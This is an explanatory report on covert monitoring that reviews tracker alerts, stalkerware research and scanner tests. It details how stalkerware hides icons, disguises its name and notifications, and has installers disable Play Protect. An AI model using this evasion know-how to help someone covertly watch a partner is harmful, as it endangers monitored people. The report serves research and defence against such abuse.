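# How covert monitoring evades anti-stalking alerts, and whether alerts from AI agent providers would fare better

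## What an anti-stalking alert is and what it depends on

An anti-stalking alert is a warning that a phone, app or online service gives a person when it finds signs that someone may be following their movements or reading their messages. The best-known kind is built into phones and appears when someone else's Bluetooth tracker seems to be travelling with the phone's owner.

The tracker is typically in a car. A woman in Volusia County, Florida, told sheriff's deputies that she found an AirTag, Apple's coin-sized tracker, in her vehicle after receiving such an alert. Deputies arrested her former partner in March 2026, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *Former Volusia County employee accused of stalking ex-girlfriend with AirTag* (2026). He admitted placing the tags but denied following her. A woman in Medford, Oregon, had an iPhone but, by her account, never got a warning. *Oregon woman sues Apple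 over ‘AirTag stalking claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports her allegation that a former boyfriend taped an AirTag under her car, where an inspection found it on 6 January. She alleges in her complaint against Apple that the tag had been there for months, according to *Apple'a 75 bin dolarlık AirTag davası* in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet.

Both are examples of covert monitoring: collecting a person's location, messages or activity without their knowledge. The monitored person is the one whose information is collected and for whom an alert is meant. The monitoring person sets up or orders the collection, and may be a partner, a parent, an employer or a stranger. Besides hidden tags, the means of covert monitoring include stalkerware and dual-use apps. Stalkerware is software that lets someone secretly watch another person through that person's own phone or computer. A dual-use app has a legitimate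 purpose, such as parental control, but can also be used for covert monitoring. The Independent's *How stalkers are weaponising Airtags and GPS trackers to harass their victims* describes a woman in England who learned only at a phone repair shop that a parental-control program was passing her location and messages to her former partner.

### How a hidden tag reports a position, and how a phone can notice it

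A tag is a small Bluetooth tracker meant for finding lost things, and it depends on other people's phones. *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026) describes how a tag broadcasts a short Bluetooth message, which includes a marker showing whether the tag is away from its owner. If it is, passing phones that pick up the message report the tag's location to a central service. The owner then queries the service to learn where the tag was last detected. The phones and the service together make up a finding network. It works well only where there are many phones nearby, which is one reason tags are more common in rich countries and in cities.

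Someone who hides a tag in another person's car can use this network to track that person, whose own phone may be among those sending the reports. But the tag's broadcast also makes it detectable. If a phone detects the same unfamiliar tag at home, at work and at a friend's house, that pattern justifies a warning. Delano and colleagues define an alert as a notice that an unrecognised tag may be travelling with the phone's user over time. The alert also lets the user respond, for example by making the tag play a sound.

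### How tracker alerts came about

Apple began selling the AirTag in April 2021. Over the next eight months at least 150 police reports from just eight precincts described abusers using the tags to stalk and harass women, according to Popular Science's *Apple sued by stalking victims over alleged AirTag tracking*. In February 2022 Apple acknowledged the misuse and added a warning for people setting up a tag. According to Apple, quoted in Fortune (2022), people were also getting false alarms because they had borrowed someone's keys or a relative had left earphones in the car.

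At first, Android users got no warning. Apple released a scanning app for them in December 2021, but it helped only those who already suspected something, knew that the app existed and ran a scan by hand. Daily Hornet's *AirTag Lawsuit Filed by Woman Who Were Stalked by Ex-Partners* describes a Michigan woman with an Android phone who moved to a new apartment in March 2023 without telling her former partner the address. He was banging on the door the same day. Two weeks later she found an AirTag under the back seat of her car, only because her niece's iPhone had shown an alert.

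In May 2023, Apple and Google proposed a common specification, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (2023), and took it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *WG Action* (Danyliw, 2024) announced an IETF working group on the subject on 1 March 2024. Without waiting for the group, Google (2024) and Apple announced alerts on both of their systems on 13 May 2024. According to PhoneArena's *Google rolls out support for unwanted tracking alerts in Android (Apple too)*, these covered iPhones with iOS 17.5 and phones with Android 6.0 or later, whichever company's system the tag was paired with.

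The common standard is still unfinished. The IETF group's charter, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*, commits the group to working with experts on gender-based violence and set July 2025 as the date for submitting a finished protocol. By April 2026 the IETF listed the group's drafts on the tag protocol and on finding tags as expired, and only the threat model as active. Delano and colleagues, who issued a new version of the threat model in August 2026, say their analysis probably does not apply to parental monitoring apps, connected cars or cloud accounts.

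Jason Nurse and Lisa Sugiura, who study technology-facilitated abuse, wrote in 2026 that companies usually add safety tools only after public pressure, and the AirTag's first three years fit that pattern. Complaints have continued since. According to the Oregon filing, Apple received more than 40,000 stalking complaints between 2021 and 2024. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026) reports that a judge declined to let an earlier case proceed as a class action, partly because the stalking incidents differed, and that dozens of people then sued individually. In England and Wales, stalking reports involving AirTags or GPS trackers rose from 57 in 2018 to 568 by the end of 2024, according to figures The Independent obtained from 18 of 44 police forces.

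These numbers are poor evidence of how often alerts work. The 2018 police figure predates the AirTag, and lawsuits probably underrepresent people whose phones warned them on the first day, because they have little reason to sue.

### Five steps, any of which can fail

An alert helps its recipient only if five things happen in order. The same would be true of a warning from a company that runs an AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools to carry out a user's instructions.

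1. Trace: the monitoring leaves a sign. A GPS tracker that reports over a cellular link, without joining a finding network, gives a phone no tag broadcast to pick up.
2. Sensing: a device or service detects the sign. The Michigan woman's Android phone showed her nothing in 2023, while her niece's iPhone detected the tag in the same car.
3. Judgement: a rule classes the sign as suspect. Phones give no alert for a tag that is near its owner, so a tag planted by a partner who lives with the monitored person passes as ordinary for much of the day.
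4. Delivery: the warning reaches the monitored person. If a father hides a tag in his child's backpack to find out where the mother has moved, the alert may appear on the child's phone, and the child may not realise what it means.
5. Response: the monitored person can act on the warning. Someone who cannot find the tag, or cannot safely remove it, stays under watch.

The judgement step has no clean technical solution. Turk, Hutchings and Beresford argue in *Can't Keep Them Away* that no detection software can tell harmful tracking from harmless tracking, because both produce the same signals. A tag in a shared car, for example, may belong to a careful spouse or a jealous one. A stricter rule for sending alerts misses more real cases, but a looser one produces more false alarms of the kind Apple described in 2022, and people who get many of those learn to ignore them.

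One scenario in the threat model combines two of the failures, because the alert comes late and the person who gets it can do little with it. Delano and colleagues built it, like their other scenarios, as a composite of reports from the field. A couple live together, and one of them somehow knows which friend the other is visiting at any given time and has started to harass the friends. The monitored partner gets an alert only eventually, since the tag spends most of its time near its owner. They suspect the car but cannot find the tag, perhaps because the seats muffle its sound. Taking the car to a mechanic would cost money, but the other partner controls the money and would notice.

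If any of the first four steps fails, the phone shows no alert, which makes the Oregon complaint hard to interpret. The phone may not have detected the tag, it may have detected the tag and classed it as harmless, or somebody may have switched the warnings off. AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026) describes another suit about the last possibility, which concerns alerts disabled with the iPhone's own passcode.

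### Who does the monitoring

Most stalkers know the person they follow, and a passcode that would hinder a stranger often doesn't stop a husband. Delano and colleagues cite a 2022 summary of stalking statistics in which nearly one in five stalkers are strangers and over 40% are acquaintances. The remaining two fifths or so are partners, former partners and relatives. Those figures cover all kinds of stalking, but in the tag cases that reach courts and newspapers, the stalkers are mostly former partners. Turk and colleagues note that thieves also plant tags on expensive cars so they can steal the cars later from somewhere quieter.

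*A Stalker’s Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018), an interview study in New York City, gives the fullest account of what abusive partners do. The threat model cites three of its figures: 72% of survivors reported that an abuser had forced or coerced them to share passwords, 41% that an abuser they lived with had gone through their device while they were not looking, and 67% that an abuser had got into their accounts remotely.

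The original study gives counts rather than those percentages. Of its 89 participants, 28 described victims sharing passwords, at least 16 described searches of a device, and 26 described abusers "hacking" into accounts. Only 39 of the participants were survivors. The other 50 were professionals, such as case managers, social workers, lawyers and police officers, who spoke about their clients. The threat model's percentages match the counts divided by 39, as if everyone counted had been a survivor. Divided by 89, the counts come to 31%, 18% and 29%. Neither set is a rate of abuse among survivors, since one professional may have had many such clients in mind. The threat model's wording also differs from the study's. In the study, many victims first shared their passwords willingly, as a sign of trust while the relationship was good, and were forced to share them later.

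The sample also wasn't designed to estimate rates, so although the study is good evidence of how the monitoring happens, it is weak evidence of how often. All 39 survivors were women and clients of the city's Family Justice Centers, and all but one said they no longer lived with the abuser.

Participants gave consistent accounts of how abusers monitored victims. Twenty described abusers who had bought the victim's phone, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a shared family plan. The researchers heard 47 accounts of tracking through ordinary location services, such as those used to find a lost phone or share a location with friends. Three cases involved confirmed spyware, and another 15 participants suspected it. "Hacking" mostly meant guessing the victim's password or using knowledge of the victim's life to answer a security question.

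Freed and colleagues call someone who monitors a person this way a "UI-bound adversary", someone who logs in as a legitimate user would and does only what the ordinary screens and buttons allow. Most security design assumes an intruder who has to break in. An alert on the monitored person's phone also assumes that nobody else reads that phone or changes its settings, which was untrue for many of the women in these focus groups.

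Most alerts have to guard against someone who has a password and a key to the house and needs no special tools, but some abusers are more capable. Turk and colleagues also describe people who alter tags or buy them already altered, and the threat model includes an abuser who works for a technology company and insists on "checking" a partner's phone.

### When the alert itself is a danger

Someone with that much access is also likely to notice when the monitoring stops. Freed and colleagues warn that uninstalling spyware can cut off an abuser's view of the victim and set off worse violence. A lawyer in their study described a client who chose to put up with digital harassment because she expected to be in more danger if she reported it. Delano and colleagues warn that an abuser may also escalate if a victim who is often in the same room takes visible security measures or destroys a tag. Destroying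 a tag also removes evidence that could have proved the tracking or identified the tag's owner. These findings come from interviews and casework, which show that the danger is real but not how often it occurs.

The danger depends on how far the victim has separated from the abuser. *Privacy and security experiences and practices of survivors of intimate partner abuse* divides such abuse into three phases: physical control by the abuser, escape, and life apart. A woman who has moved to another town can pull a tag out of her car and take it to the police. For a woman still living with the man who planted it, it may be safer to leave the tag in place, keep driving to the places he expects, and plan from somewhere else with an advocate, so that he can't tell she has responded to the alert.

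A loud, prompt warning is therefore not always best. In the scenario with the technology worker, the monitored partner is afraid to install a scanning app because the other partner would see it, and an alert on the phone would be just as unsafe. Delano and colleagues suggest that such a person might benefit from a log of recent alerts that they could view on another phone or a computer that the abuser does not check.

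## Phone apps that hide their names, icons and notifications

Detecting a monitoring app ought to be easier than detecting a tag under a car seat, because the app runs on the monitored person's own phone. The operating system starts the app, gives it data and turns on the microphone for it, so the app leaves traces that the phone can detect with almost no extra work. The failures come later, when the sign of monitoring reaches the wrong person or reaches the monitored person in a form they don't understand.

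Nearly all the research concerns Android, Google's phone operating system. Android lets people sideload apps (install them from outside the official store, Google Play), and people install most stalkerware this way.

### What Android shows a phone's owner

An ordinary app has an icon in the launcher, the screen that lists the phone's apps, and appears among the recently used apps after someone opens it. Since Android 8, apps have had to show a persistent notification while using the camera or microphone in the background. Android 12 added a symbol that appears at the top of the screen whenever an app uses the camera or microphone. It also added a privacy dashboard, which lists the apps that used the phone's location, camera or microphone in the past 24 hours.

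The settings also list what each app may do. Before Android 13, an app with access to stored files had one vague permission for files and media. Newer apps have separate entries for photos, videos and audio. *Catch Me If You Scan* (Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings, 2025) points out that this gives a monitored person who checks the settings clearer evidence. Since Android 11, the system has also withdrawn sensitive permissions from apps that nobody has opened for a few months.

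An Android status bar that shows no sign of monitoring is weak evidence that nobody is reading the phone's messages. *No Privacy Among Spies* (Liu, Rao et al., 2023) analyzed 14 leading Android spyware apps, all of which could collect text messages, call logs, contacts and calendar entries. Once an app has permission to read these, it can do so without alerting the phone's owner. Of the basic kinds of collection, only location and sound recording normally produce a visible sign.

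### Disguised names, missing icons and blank notifications

Liu and colleagues chose their 14 apps by the popularity of the sellers' websites, leaving out duplicates, broken apps and anything in Google Play. They turned each app back into readable code, ran it on a phone, then wrote a test app with the same functions to confirm their findings.

Thirteen of the 14 apps contained code to remove their own icon from the launcher. This worked up to Android 9, so a person scrolling through their apps would have seen nothing unfamiliar. Android 10 blocked the usual method by showing the icon anyway, so eleven of the apps switched to a harmless icon and a name, such as "Wi-Fi" or "SyncService", that could pass for part of the phone.

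Two apps stayed out of the launcher even on Android 12 because they met one of the exceptions to Android 10's rule. Early builds of Android 10 had a narrower exception that no working spyware app could have met, but later builds loosened it. When Liu and colleagues reported one app's method, Google decided it was not a security vulnerability and noted that hiding an icon breaks Google Play's rules. None of the 14 apps was in Google Play, so those rules had no effect on them.

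An app cannot as easily avoid a notification that Android requires, but its developer can make it uninformative. Vijay and colleagues found a monitoring suite from May 2025 whose persistent notification is titled "Foreground Service", a programmer's term for the kind of background work that the notification should reveal. The same company's child-safety app, which is on Google Play, has used a transparent image as its notification icon since May 2018. Both apps meet Android's technical requirement without giving a monitored person any reason to look closer.

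The person installing the app can also switch its notification off altogether. According to Liu and colleagues, spyware apps require this during set-up.

The camera and microphone symbols can go unnoticed even if an app doesn't tamper with them. They work best for long recordings, but a photograph or screenshot takes less than a second. Nobody sees the symbols while the phone is in a pocket or handbag. During a phone call, the microphone symbol is already on, so a second app that records the call adds no new sign.

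### Permission prompts and the person holding the phone

Permission prompts are designed to protect the person holding the phone. If a torch app requests access to messages, its user has good reason to refuse. With stalkerware, the person doing the monitoring holds the phone during set-up and accepts every prompt on behalf of the person being monitored. All four app families that Vijay and colleagues studied require temporary physical access to the phone for this. Liu and colleagues write that this step "entirely undermines the Android app permission model", and they expect little benefit from any further restriction that a user can lift by granting a permission.

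Since Android 12, the location prompt has offered a choice between a precise and an approximate position. When Vijay and colleagues picked the approximate option during set-up, one app stopped working and another kept sending them back to the settings until they chose the precise one. The monitored person, for whose benefit Google added the choice, would never have seen it.

Some monitored people do not even have the phone first. Abusers have given partners and children phones with stalkerware already on them.

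Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Thwart Me If You Can*, measured how much sellers rely on the installer. They analyzed 8,421 samples of 3,143 apps, collected up to December 2022 by the Coalition Against Stalkerware, an alliance of security companies, survivor networks and digital-rights groups. They searched the code for permissions and functions linked to nine kinds of monitoring, and ran many of the apps on simulated phones. About 91% of the samples could track location, 70% could read text messages and 54% could read call logs.

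Of the samples, 765 (9%) requested no permissions. When the researchers ran them, they found installation guides that explain to the person doing the monitoring how to install the real stalkerware on a given version of Android, grant its permissions, and turn off the settings and notifications that might expose it. Google Play Protect, Android's built-in security service, did not flag the guides because they request no dangerous permissions.

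The stalkerware itself often comes with similar directions. Most of the apps explain how to turn off Play Protect. Nearly a third of the samples (2,674) ask the installer to give them administrator status, which exempts them from Android's battery-saving limits on background apps. Some check the phone for antivirus software and advise the installer to remove it. In each case the protection works as Google designed it, but the installer has the phone in hand and overrides it.

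The main visible effect of new Android restrictions on the samples was longer instructions. One app had 21 versions for different Android releases, and those for Android 9 and later had a growing list of directions about batteries and permissions. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that Android's changes up to version 13 did little to reduce what stalkerware can do. For example, Android 11 narrowed a permission that apps use for logging calls, yet 136 of the 335 samples built for Android 11 or later could still log calls.

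That conclusion is plausible, but there is least data on the newest versions of Android. Each app declares which version its developer built it for, and many restrictions apply only to apps that declare a recent one. Only 44 samples declared Android 12 or 13. The call-logging figure is also consistent with a modest effect, since 136 of 335 is 41%, compared with 54% for the whole collection. Jadhav and colleagues argue that their samples are recent because half of them first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners, after 2022. But the collection closed in December 2022, so those dates probably show when somebody uploaded a file, not when a developer wrote it. The researchers also acknowledge that code for logging calls does not prove that an app ever logged one.

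Google could not simply ban every function that stalkerware uses, because other people depend on some of them. Accessibility services, for example, let a program read the screen aloud to a blind user, but 600 of the samples used them to capture what the monitored person read or typed. Blocking that access outright would also break screen readers. Google also keeps older apps working on newer phones, so it introduces many restrictions slowly or lets apps opt out of them.

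Restrictions that do not depend on anyone's consent have worked better. Android 10 stopped background apps from reading the clipboard, where the phone keeps copied text, and none of the 14 apps that Liu and colleagues studied could read it after that change. Android 8 limited background apps to a few location updates an hour. Jadhav and colleagues consider this effective at limiting real-time tracking, although an app can still receive several positions in one update. Restricting call recording has had more mixed results. After Android 9 closed a direct way to record both sides of a call, spyware apps resorted to the microphone, which is meant to capture only the phone user's side, and some found ways to record the other side as well.

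### Google Play's rules and the app that split in two

Google also decides which apps are allowed in Google Play. In October 2018 it limited access to text messages and call logs to apps that needed them for their main purpose, and set a compliance deadline of 9 January 2019. In October 2020 it explicitly banned stalkerware. Monitoring apps could stay if they were for parents or employers, did not hide what they did, and showed a persistent notification and an icon that clearly identified them.

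The 2020 ban had a large gap. As quoted by Security Magazine, it barred apps from tracking a spouse without their knowledge or permission "unless a persistent notification is displayed". Google has since closed the gap. Its current policy forbids apps that track a spouse, even if the spouse knows and agrees and the app displays a notification. Permitted monitoring apps must also contain a label called the monitoring-tool flag, which helps Google's reviewers recognise acceptable apps, according to the company's *Use of the isMonitoringTool Flag*. The label is in the app's files, so it doesn't warn the person being monitored.

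In *Stalkerware won't disappear with a notification*, the campaign group Privacy International doubted that notifications were the right remedy. It also objected to the exemption for parents, who, unlike employers, do not have to answer for their monitoring.

Vijay and colleagues studied how the 2018 and 2020 rules affected real apps. They collected 82 app files dating from March 2012 to mid-2025, of which 75 were official releases and seven were copies from unofficial markets. The official releases belong to four families, each from a different developer. Where they could, the researchers compared versions from just before and just after each change in the rules or in Android. They read the code and ran apps on two test phones. They bought no subscriptions, so they could examine paid features only by reading the code.

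| App family | After the 2018 limits on messages and call logs | After the 2020 ban on stalkerware |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-theft app | Left Google Play in 2019; sideloaded versions kept the access | Returned to the store in 2023 with a reduced version, without the flag; fuller versions stayed on the developer's website |
| Remote-camera app | Unaffected, as it had never used that access | Left the store in late 2021; came back as a viewer, with the full app on the developer's website |
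| Child-monitoring app | Kept the access until December 2019, 11 months past the deadline | Added the flag in June 2023; a more powerful sister app outside the store still lacked it in 2025 |
| App sold for watching partners, never in Google Play | No response | No response; took a new name as a parental tool in 2024 |

Developers inside the store complied with both rules late and only in part, while those outside it ignored the rules and were slow to adopt newer versions of Android. The app for watching partners declared old Android versions as its target for years, which exempted it from many newer privacy limits. When it became a parental tool in 2024, its functions and appearance stayed the same.

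The remote-camera family is the clearest example of the limits of store rules. Google Play carried the whole app until late 2021. After Google removed it, the developer split it into two parts. The viewer, now in Google Play, goes on the monitoring person's phone and collects nothing there. The part that does the monitoring goes on the monitored person's phone and comes from the developer's website. Google's requirement for a clear icon and a persistent notification therefore applies only to the viewer, whose user already knows about the monitoring.

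Versions of the viewer released after 2020 also linked to the sideloaded app, which the ban forbids. Vijay and colleagues count the viewer's missing flag as another violation. That argument is weaker than the one about the links, because the viewer collects nothing and so is arguably not a monitoring tool.

The rules did change the apps in the store. The Google Play versions ask for fewer permissions than the sideloaded ones, and most can no longer read messages and call logs. The anti-theft family's store version takes a photo only after someone fails to unlock the phone, while a sideloaded version takes one secretly on remote command and can also read what other apps show on the screen.

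Vijay and colleagues conclude that rules like these mostly displace abusive functions rather than eliminate them. The evidence is good for these four families, since two developers moved the forbidden functions to their own websites and the other two already sold them there. But the researchers chose the families partly because they were still active, so the sample could not have included a developer whom the rules had driven out of business. They also studied versions of apps and had no figures on how many people install them. If the trouble of sideloading deters half of the jealous partners who would have used an app from Google Play, the rules protect many people even though every function is still available somewhere. Whether switching to another tool takes extra effort will also matter with AI agents.

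The unofficial copies seem less dangerous. Four of the seven appeared to be the original apps hosted on another site, one had lost its surveillance functions and showed advertisements, and two contained little more than advice to download the official app.

Vijay and colleagues found no shared servers or custom code among the four competing developers, yet their apps behave alike. All four app families set timers to keep their monitoring going, nearly all the apps restart with the phone, and three families use accessibility services to read the screen. A developer can change an app's name or file from one release to the next, but these behaviors have lasted for years. The researchers therefore recommend that detection tools give more weight to an app's behavior than to its name.

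### Making sideloading harder

If store rules push stalkerware into sideloading, limits on sideloading might catch it. iPhones offer a rough comparison. When Liu and colleagues wrote, Apple did not support sideloading, and consumer spyware ran only on iPhones after someone had removed Apple's restrictions, a process that took 41 steps in one popular guide. UC San Diego's account of the research, *This is What Happens When Your Phone is Spying on You*, describes iPhone spyware as far more limited than Android spyware. A partner who knows the password can still read an iPhone owner's backups or shared accounts without installing anything. None of the three studies examined Apple's store.

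Android has changed since the last of the Jadhav samples. Android 14 and later versions put stricter controls on sideloaded apps that use accessibility services, and Jadhav and colleagues expect these to have a significant impact. They also mention that Android 15 requires new and updated apps to target more recent versions, but think this will matter mainly inside Google Play. They tested neither change. In the newer Cambridge samples, sideloaded apps from 2024 and 2025 still contain code for reading the screen through accessibility services, so developers have not given up on the method, though it may not work on the newest phones.

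A larger change began in 2026, when Google started requiring developers to prove who they are and register their apps. In its March post *Android developer verification* (2026), Google said it had found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, and that it wanted to stop anonymous developers from repeatedly coming back. The requirement took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google's developer guide, also titled *Android developer verification*, lists the seven app stores that the first phase covers.

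From January 2027 the requirement will extend to all countries and, over several months, to every source of apps, according to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026). It applies to old phones as well as new ones, back to Android 7. But in early December 2026, even in the first four countries, it did not yet cover apps downloaded from a seller's website, where most stalkerware comes from.

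Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that registered apps already make up more than 99% of Android installs. But stalkerware is so rare compared with ordinary apps that nearly all of it could still be unregistered.

Google verifies the developer's identity, but its *Frequently asked questions* states that the process collects no information about an app's content or functions. A seller willing to give a name could therefore register, and several already present themselves as respectable makers of parental controls. Registration would at least give Google and the police someone to hold responsible, and make it harder for a seller Google had banned to return under another name. It would not make the app more visible on the monitored person's phone.

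People can still install apps from unregistered developers through a slower route that Google launched in August 2026 and calls the advanced flow. The person with the phone has to confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone, wait 24 hours and prove again that they can unlock it. Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) explains that the restart and the delay are meant to disrupt scams in which a caller talks a victim through installing a malicious app. The design makes sense against such a caller because the victim is holding the phone, and a day's pause gives them time to think or ask somebody.

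Google makes the same assumption here as in its permission prompts. A husband who installs stalkerware on his wife's phone can truthfully answer that no caller is coaching him. The delay protects people least when they live with the person monitoring them, since a husband who knows his wife's passcode can pick up her phone again the following evening. It should help more against someone with only brief access, such as a colleague or a guest, who would now need the phone twice, a day apart.

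Google says the setting carries over to a new phone on the same account, so someone who suspects that a partner has used this route would not undo it by buying another phone. Google also says that turning the setting off stops new unregistered apps from installing and existing ones from updating.

### Signs meant for the monitored person

The three research groups also propose measures that would work after the installer no longer has the phone. Liu and colleagues want nearly every app to have an icon, the privacy dashboard to record all access to sensitive data, and the phone to remind its owner periodically about apps with too many permissions. Vijay and colleagues suggest that when an app does something like hide its icon while reading the phone's location, the phone should repeatedly show a warning that nobody can dismiss. Jadhav and colleagues would delay the most far-reaching permissions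 and let the phone's owner send a chosen app an old location instead of the current one.

The repeated warning most directly counters an installer who switches everything off, but it would also be the most dangerous option in some homes, because an abuser who checks the phone would see it too. Giving the app an old location is less likely to provoke him at once, because the app keeps running and sending reports, though a location that never changes could make him suspicious. These are all recommendations, and none of the three papers tests them with people living with an abuser.

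For now, the researchers advise checking the privacy dashboard and the full list of apps in the phone's settings, according to UC San Diego. That list can include apps that have no icon in the launcher. But if an app is listed as "Wi-Fi", only someone who knows which names belong on the phone is likely to notice it.

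## Scanners that look for hidden apps, and where their warnings appear

A security app can check a phone for someone who doesn't know which apps belong on it. The well-known antivirus products for Android look for stalkerware along with other harmful software, and a few smaller apps look almost only for stalkerware. If a scanner finds something, it has to warn the user on a phone that somebody else may be reading.

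### Names, signatures and behaviour

The simplest scanners compare the package names of the apps on a phone with a list of known stalkerware. A package name is an internal identifier separate from the name under the icon, so a scanner can still recognize a listed app that appears on the screen as "Wi-Fi". But developers choose package names too, so a seller can evade the list by releasing the same program under a new one. *Comparing User Perceptions of Anti-Stalkerware Apps with the Technical Reality* (Fassl, Anell and colleagues, 2022) analyzed two security apps downloaded in June 2020. One of them, Anti Spy Mobile PRO, relied mainly on 494 package names stored inside the app. The list could change only when the user installed an update, and updates had been sparse since 2018.

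A scanner can also look for a signature, which is a characteristic pattern in an app's code or a digital fingerprint of its file. The second app, Lookout Mobile Security, regularly downloaded new signatures from its maker's servers. Signatures only work for apps that somebody has already found and analysed. They can still match after an app is renamed, but changes to its code can break the match. *Current Research, Challenges, and Future Directions in Stalkerware*, a review of 104 studies, identifies modified code and dual-purpose apps as weak points of existing tools.

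A scanner has to judge apps that are on no list by their permissions or their behaviour. Anti Spy Mobile PRO gave each app points for access to location, the microphone and text messages, and called it suspicious above a certain score. By that rule, the messaging app Signal was as suspicious as two spyware apps the researchers had installed. Behaviour would be better evidence, but Android isolates apps from one another, so an ordinary security app can observe little of what the others do.

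Google's Play Protect can observe more of what apps do. In November 2024, Google announced live threat detection, which analyses how apps use sensitive permissions and interact with other apps, and which focused first on stalkerware (Google, 2024). In May 2025, Google said it would also alert people to apps that hide or change their icons (Google, 2025).

A scanner can't tell from the code alone whether a dual-use app is being used as stalkerware. Google staff write in *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) that the critical difference between stalkerware and a legitimate parental or company app is consent, which a scanner can't observe. There is also no official body that decides which apps count as stalkerware, as the German testing lab AV-TEST pointed out in *Stopped in its Tracks* (2021), so companies differ in which apps they flag. Fassl and colleagues found that one of their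 scanners listed an app for locating children as well-known spyware, while the other classed it as safe.

*Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) tested 20 sideloaded parental-control apps, five of which had no parenting features such as time limits or content filters. Play Protect flagged 13 of the apps, and eight matched published indicators of known stalkerware. The two methods disagreed on 11 apps. Play Protect missed three of the eight that matched an indicator and flagged eight of the 12 that did not.

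### The September 2025 test

The most recent comparison of scanners is *Stalkerware Test 2025*, which the Austrian testing lab AV-Comparatives ran with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. They tested 13 well-known security products against 17 popular stalkerware apps. For each stalkerware app, the testers bought the most expensive licence, followed the seller's instructions on a Samsung phone with Android 15 and granted every permission. If the seller suggested hiding the icon or clearing traces of the installation, they did that too.

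They then tested the security products one at a time, running up to three scans with each and using the most sensitive settings for the last. A product scored a detection if it showed the user a clear warning during any scan. The lab kept the names of the stalkerware apps secret so that abusers could not look up which scanner misses which app.

| Stalkerware apps detected, out of 17 | Security products |
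|---|---|
| 17 (100%) | Malwarebytes |
| 16 (94%) | Bitdefender, ESET, Kaspersky, McAfee |
| 15 (88%) | Avast, Avira, F-Secure |
| 14 (82%) | Norton, Sophos |
| 11 (65%) | G Data |
| 10 (59%) | Trend Micro |
| 9 (53%) | Google Play Protect |

The most sensitive settings found nothing that a normal full scan had missed. One of the stalkerware apps stopped Norton's product from working properly.

Play Protect's last place matters most because so many Android phones have it by default. EFF calls the result unsurprising, since some sellers tell the installer to disable Play Protect. AV-Comparatives does not say whether its testers turned it back on before scoring it, or whether live threat detection was running on the Samsung phone. The 53% may therefore reflect both apps that Play Protect failed to recognise and apps it could not examine.

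### Earlier tests, and what 17 apps can show

AV-Comparatives first tested ten Android products against 20 stalkerware apps in November 2019. Detection ranged from 30% to 95%, according to SoS-VO's *Stalkerware Detection Rates Are Improving Across Antivirus Products*. When the lab repeated the test in May 2020, nine of the ten products scored between 75% and 95%. The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Antiviruses Detect Stalkerware More Effectively Than Before* describes a single set of 20 apps for both rounds, so companies may have achieved some of the gain just by adding those apps to their lists.

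AV-Comparatives tested ten products in 2021, again with 20 stalkerware apps. According to its *Spotlight on Security*, seven detected at least 80% of the apps, two detected 70% and one detected 50%. EFF calls the 2025 results a marked improvement, which is fair for the leading products. Five scored 94% or more in 2025, while only one scored above 85% in 2021. All ten products from 2021 were tested again in 2025, and their average rose only from just under 80% to about 85%.

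The rankings of individual products also changed. G Data had the only perfect score in 2021 but fell to 65% in 2025. Trend Micro found all 29 stalkerware apps in AV-TEST's trial of July 2021, but only ten of 17 four years later. Someone who relies on an old test could easily choose a poor scanner. Play Protect was not among the ten products in 2021, but AV-TEST included it that year, and it reported 31% of the apps.

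The test used 17 apps, so each counts for about six percentage points, and first and second place differ by one app. Even if the 17 had been a random sample of all stalkerware, a product that detected every one could still miss about one stalkerware app in six, and Play Protect's true detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 75%. By comparison, the lab's general test of Android security products, *Mobile Security Review 2025* (2025), used more than 3,300 malware samples.

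The testers also chose popular apps rather than a random sample. Security companies are most likely to have studied popular apps, so the scores probably overstate how well the scanners detect obscure or newly renamed ones. Jadhav and colleagues found a much lower detection rate in their collection. On average, only 29% of the roughly 61 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged a given sample, although at least one engine flagged nearly every sample that the service recognised. This doesn't contradict the 2025 test, because most of those engines weren't among its 13 products. It does suggest that a person's protection depends heavily on which scanner they have.

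A detection rate also leaves out false alarms, so a scanner that flagged every app with access to location would score very well.

### Vague labels on a watched screen

Most of the products in the 2025 test used generic labels, such as "Malware detected" or "Threat detected". AV-TEST had found similarly vague categories in 2021. A few products in the 2025 test used plainer words, such as "spyware" or "this app can spy on you", and briefly explained what the app could do. The wording matters because ordinary malware usually comes from a stranger, and the obvious response is to delete it. A woman who reads "Potential unwanted app detected" has little reason to suspect that someone she lives with installed the app and will notice when it stops reporting.

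None of the products deleted stalkerware automatically, which AV-Comparatives considers right. But most recommended immediate removal without mentioning any risk. Only Kaspersky's app warned about the possible consequences. This seems to be a change, since AV-TEST described the app in 2021 as recommending immediate removal. Kaspersky's app was also the only one the testers could not get from Google Play, so a person who wanted its warning would have had to sideload it.

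According to *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion*, Play Protect turns stalkerware off as well as warning about it, and an abuser who stops receiving reports may conclude that the monitored person deleted the app. The same Google staff learned from domestic abuse support groups that targets often already know about the stalkerware and leave it in place for fear of retaliation, so a warning gives them no new information.

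All 13 products showed their warnings in the security app or as a notification on the phone, the device the abuser is watching. Of the samples that Jadhav and colleagues analysed, 43% could take screenshots at intervals, and 144 (just under 2%) tracked notifications. An abuser could therefore learn of the warning as soon as the monitored person does, or sooner if that person isn't looking at the phone.

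### Sending the warning somewhere else

The Coalition Against Stalkerware, in *Information for tech companies*, advises security companies to notify the user through a separate channel, such as email, when a scanner already on the phone catches stalkerware being installed. The person holding the phone is then probably the installer, who can dismiss a warning on the screen, but an email may still be there when the owner next checks the account. For stalkerware that a scanner finds later, as in the 2025 test, the Coalition asks for a clear description of the threat and a free choice about removal, and doesn't mention a separate channel. AV-Comparatives and EFF would like one in that case too, but none of the 13 products tested used one.

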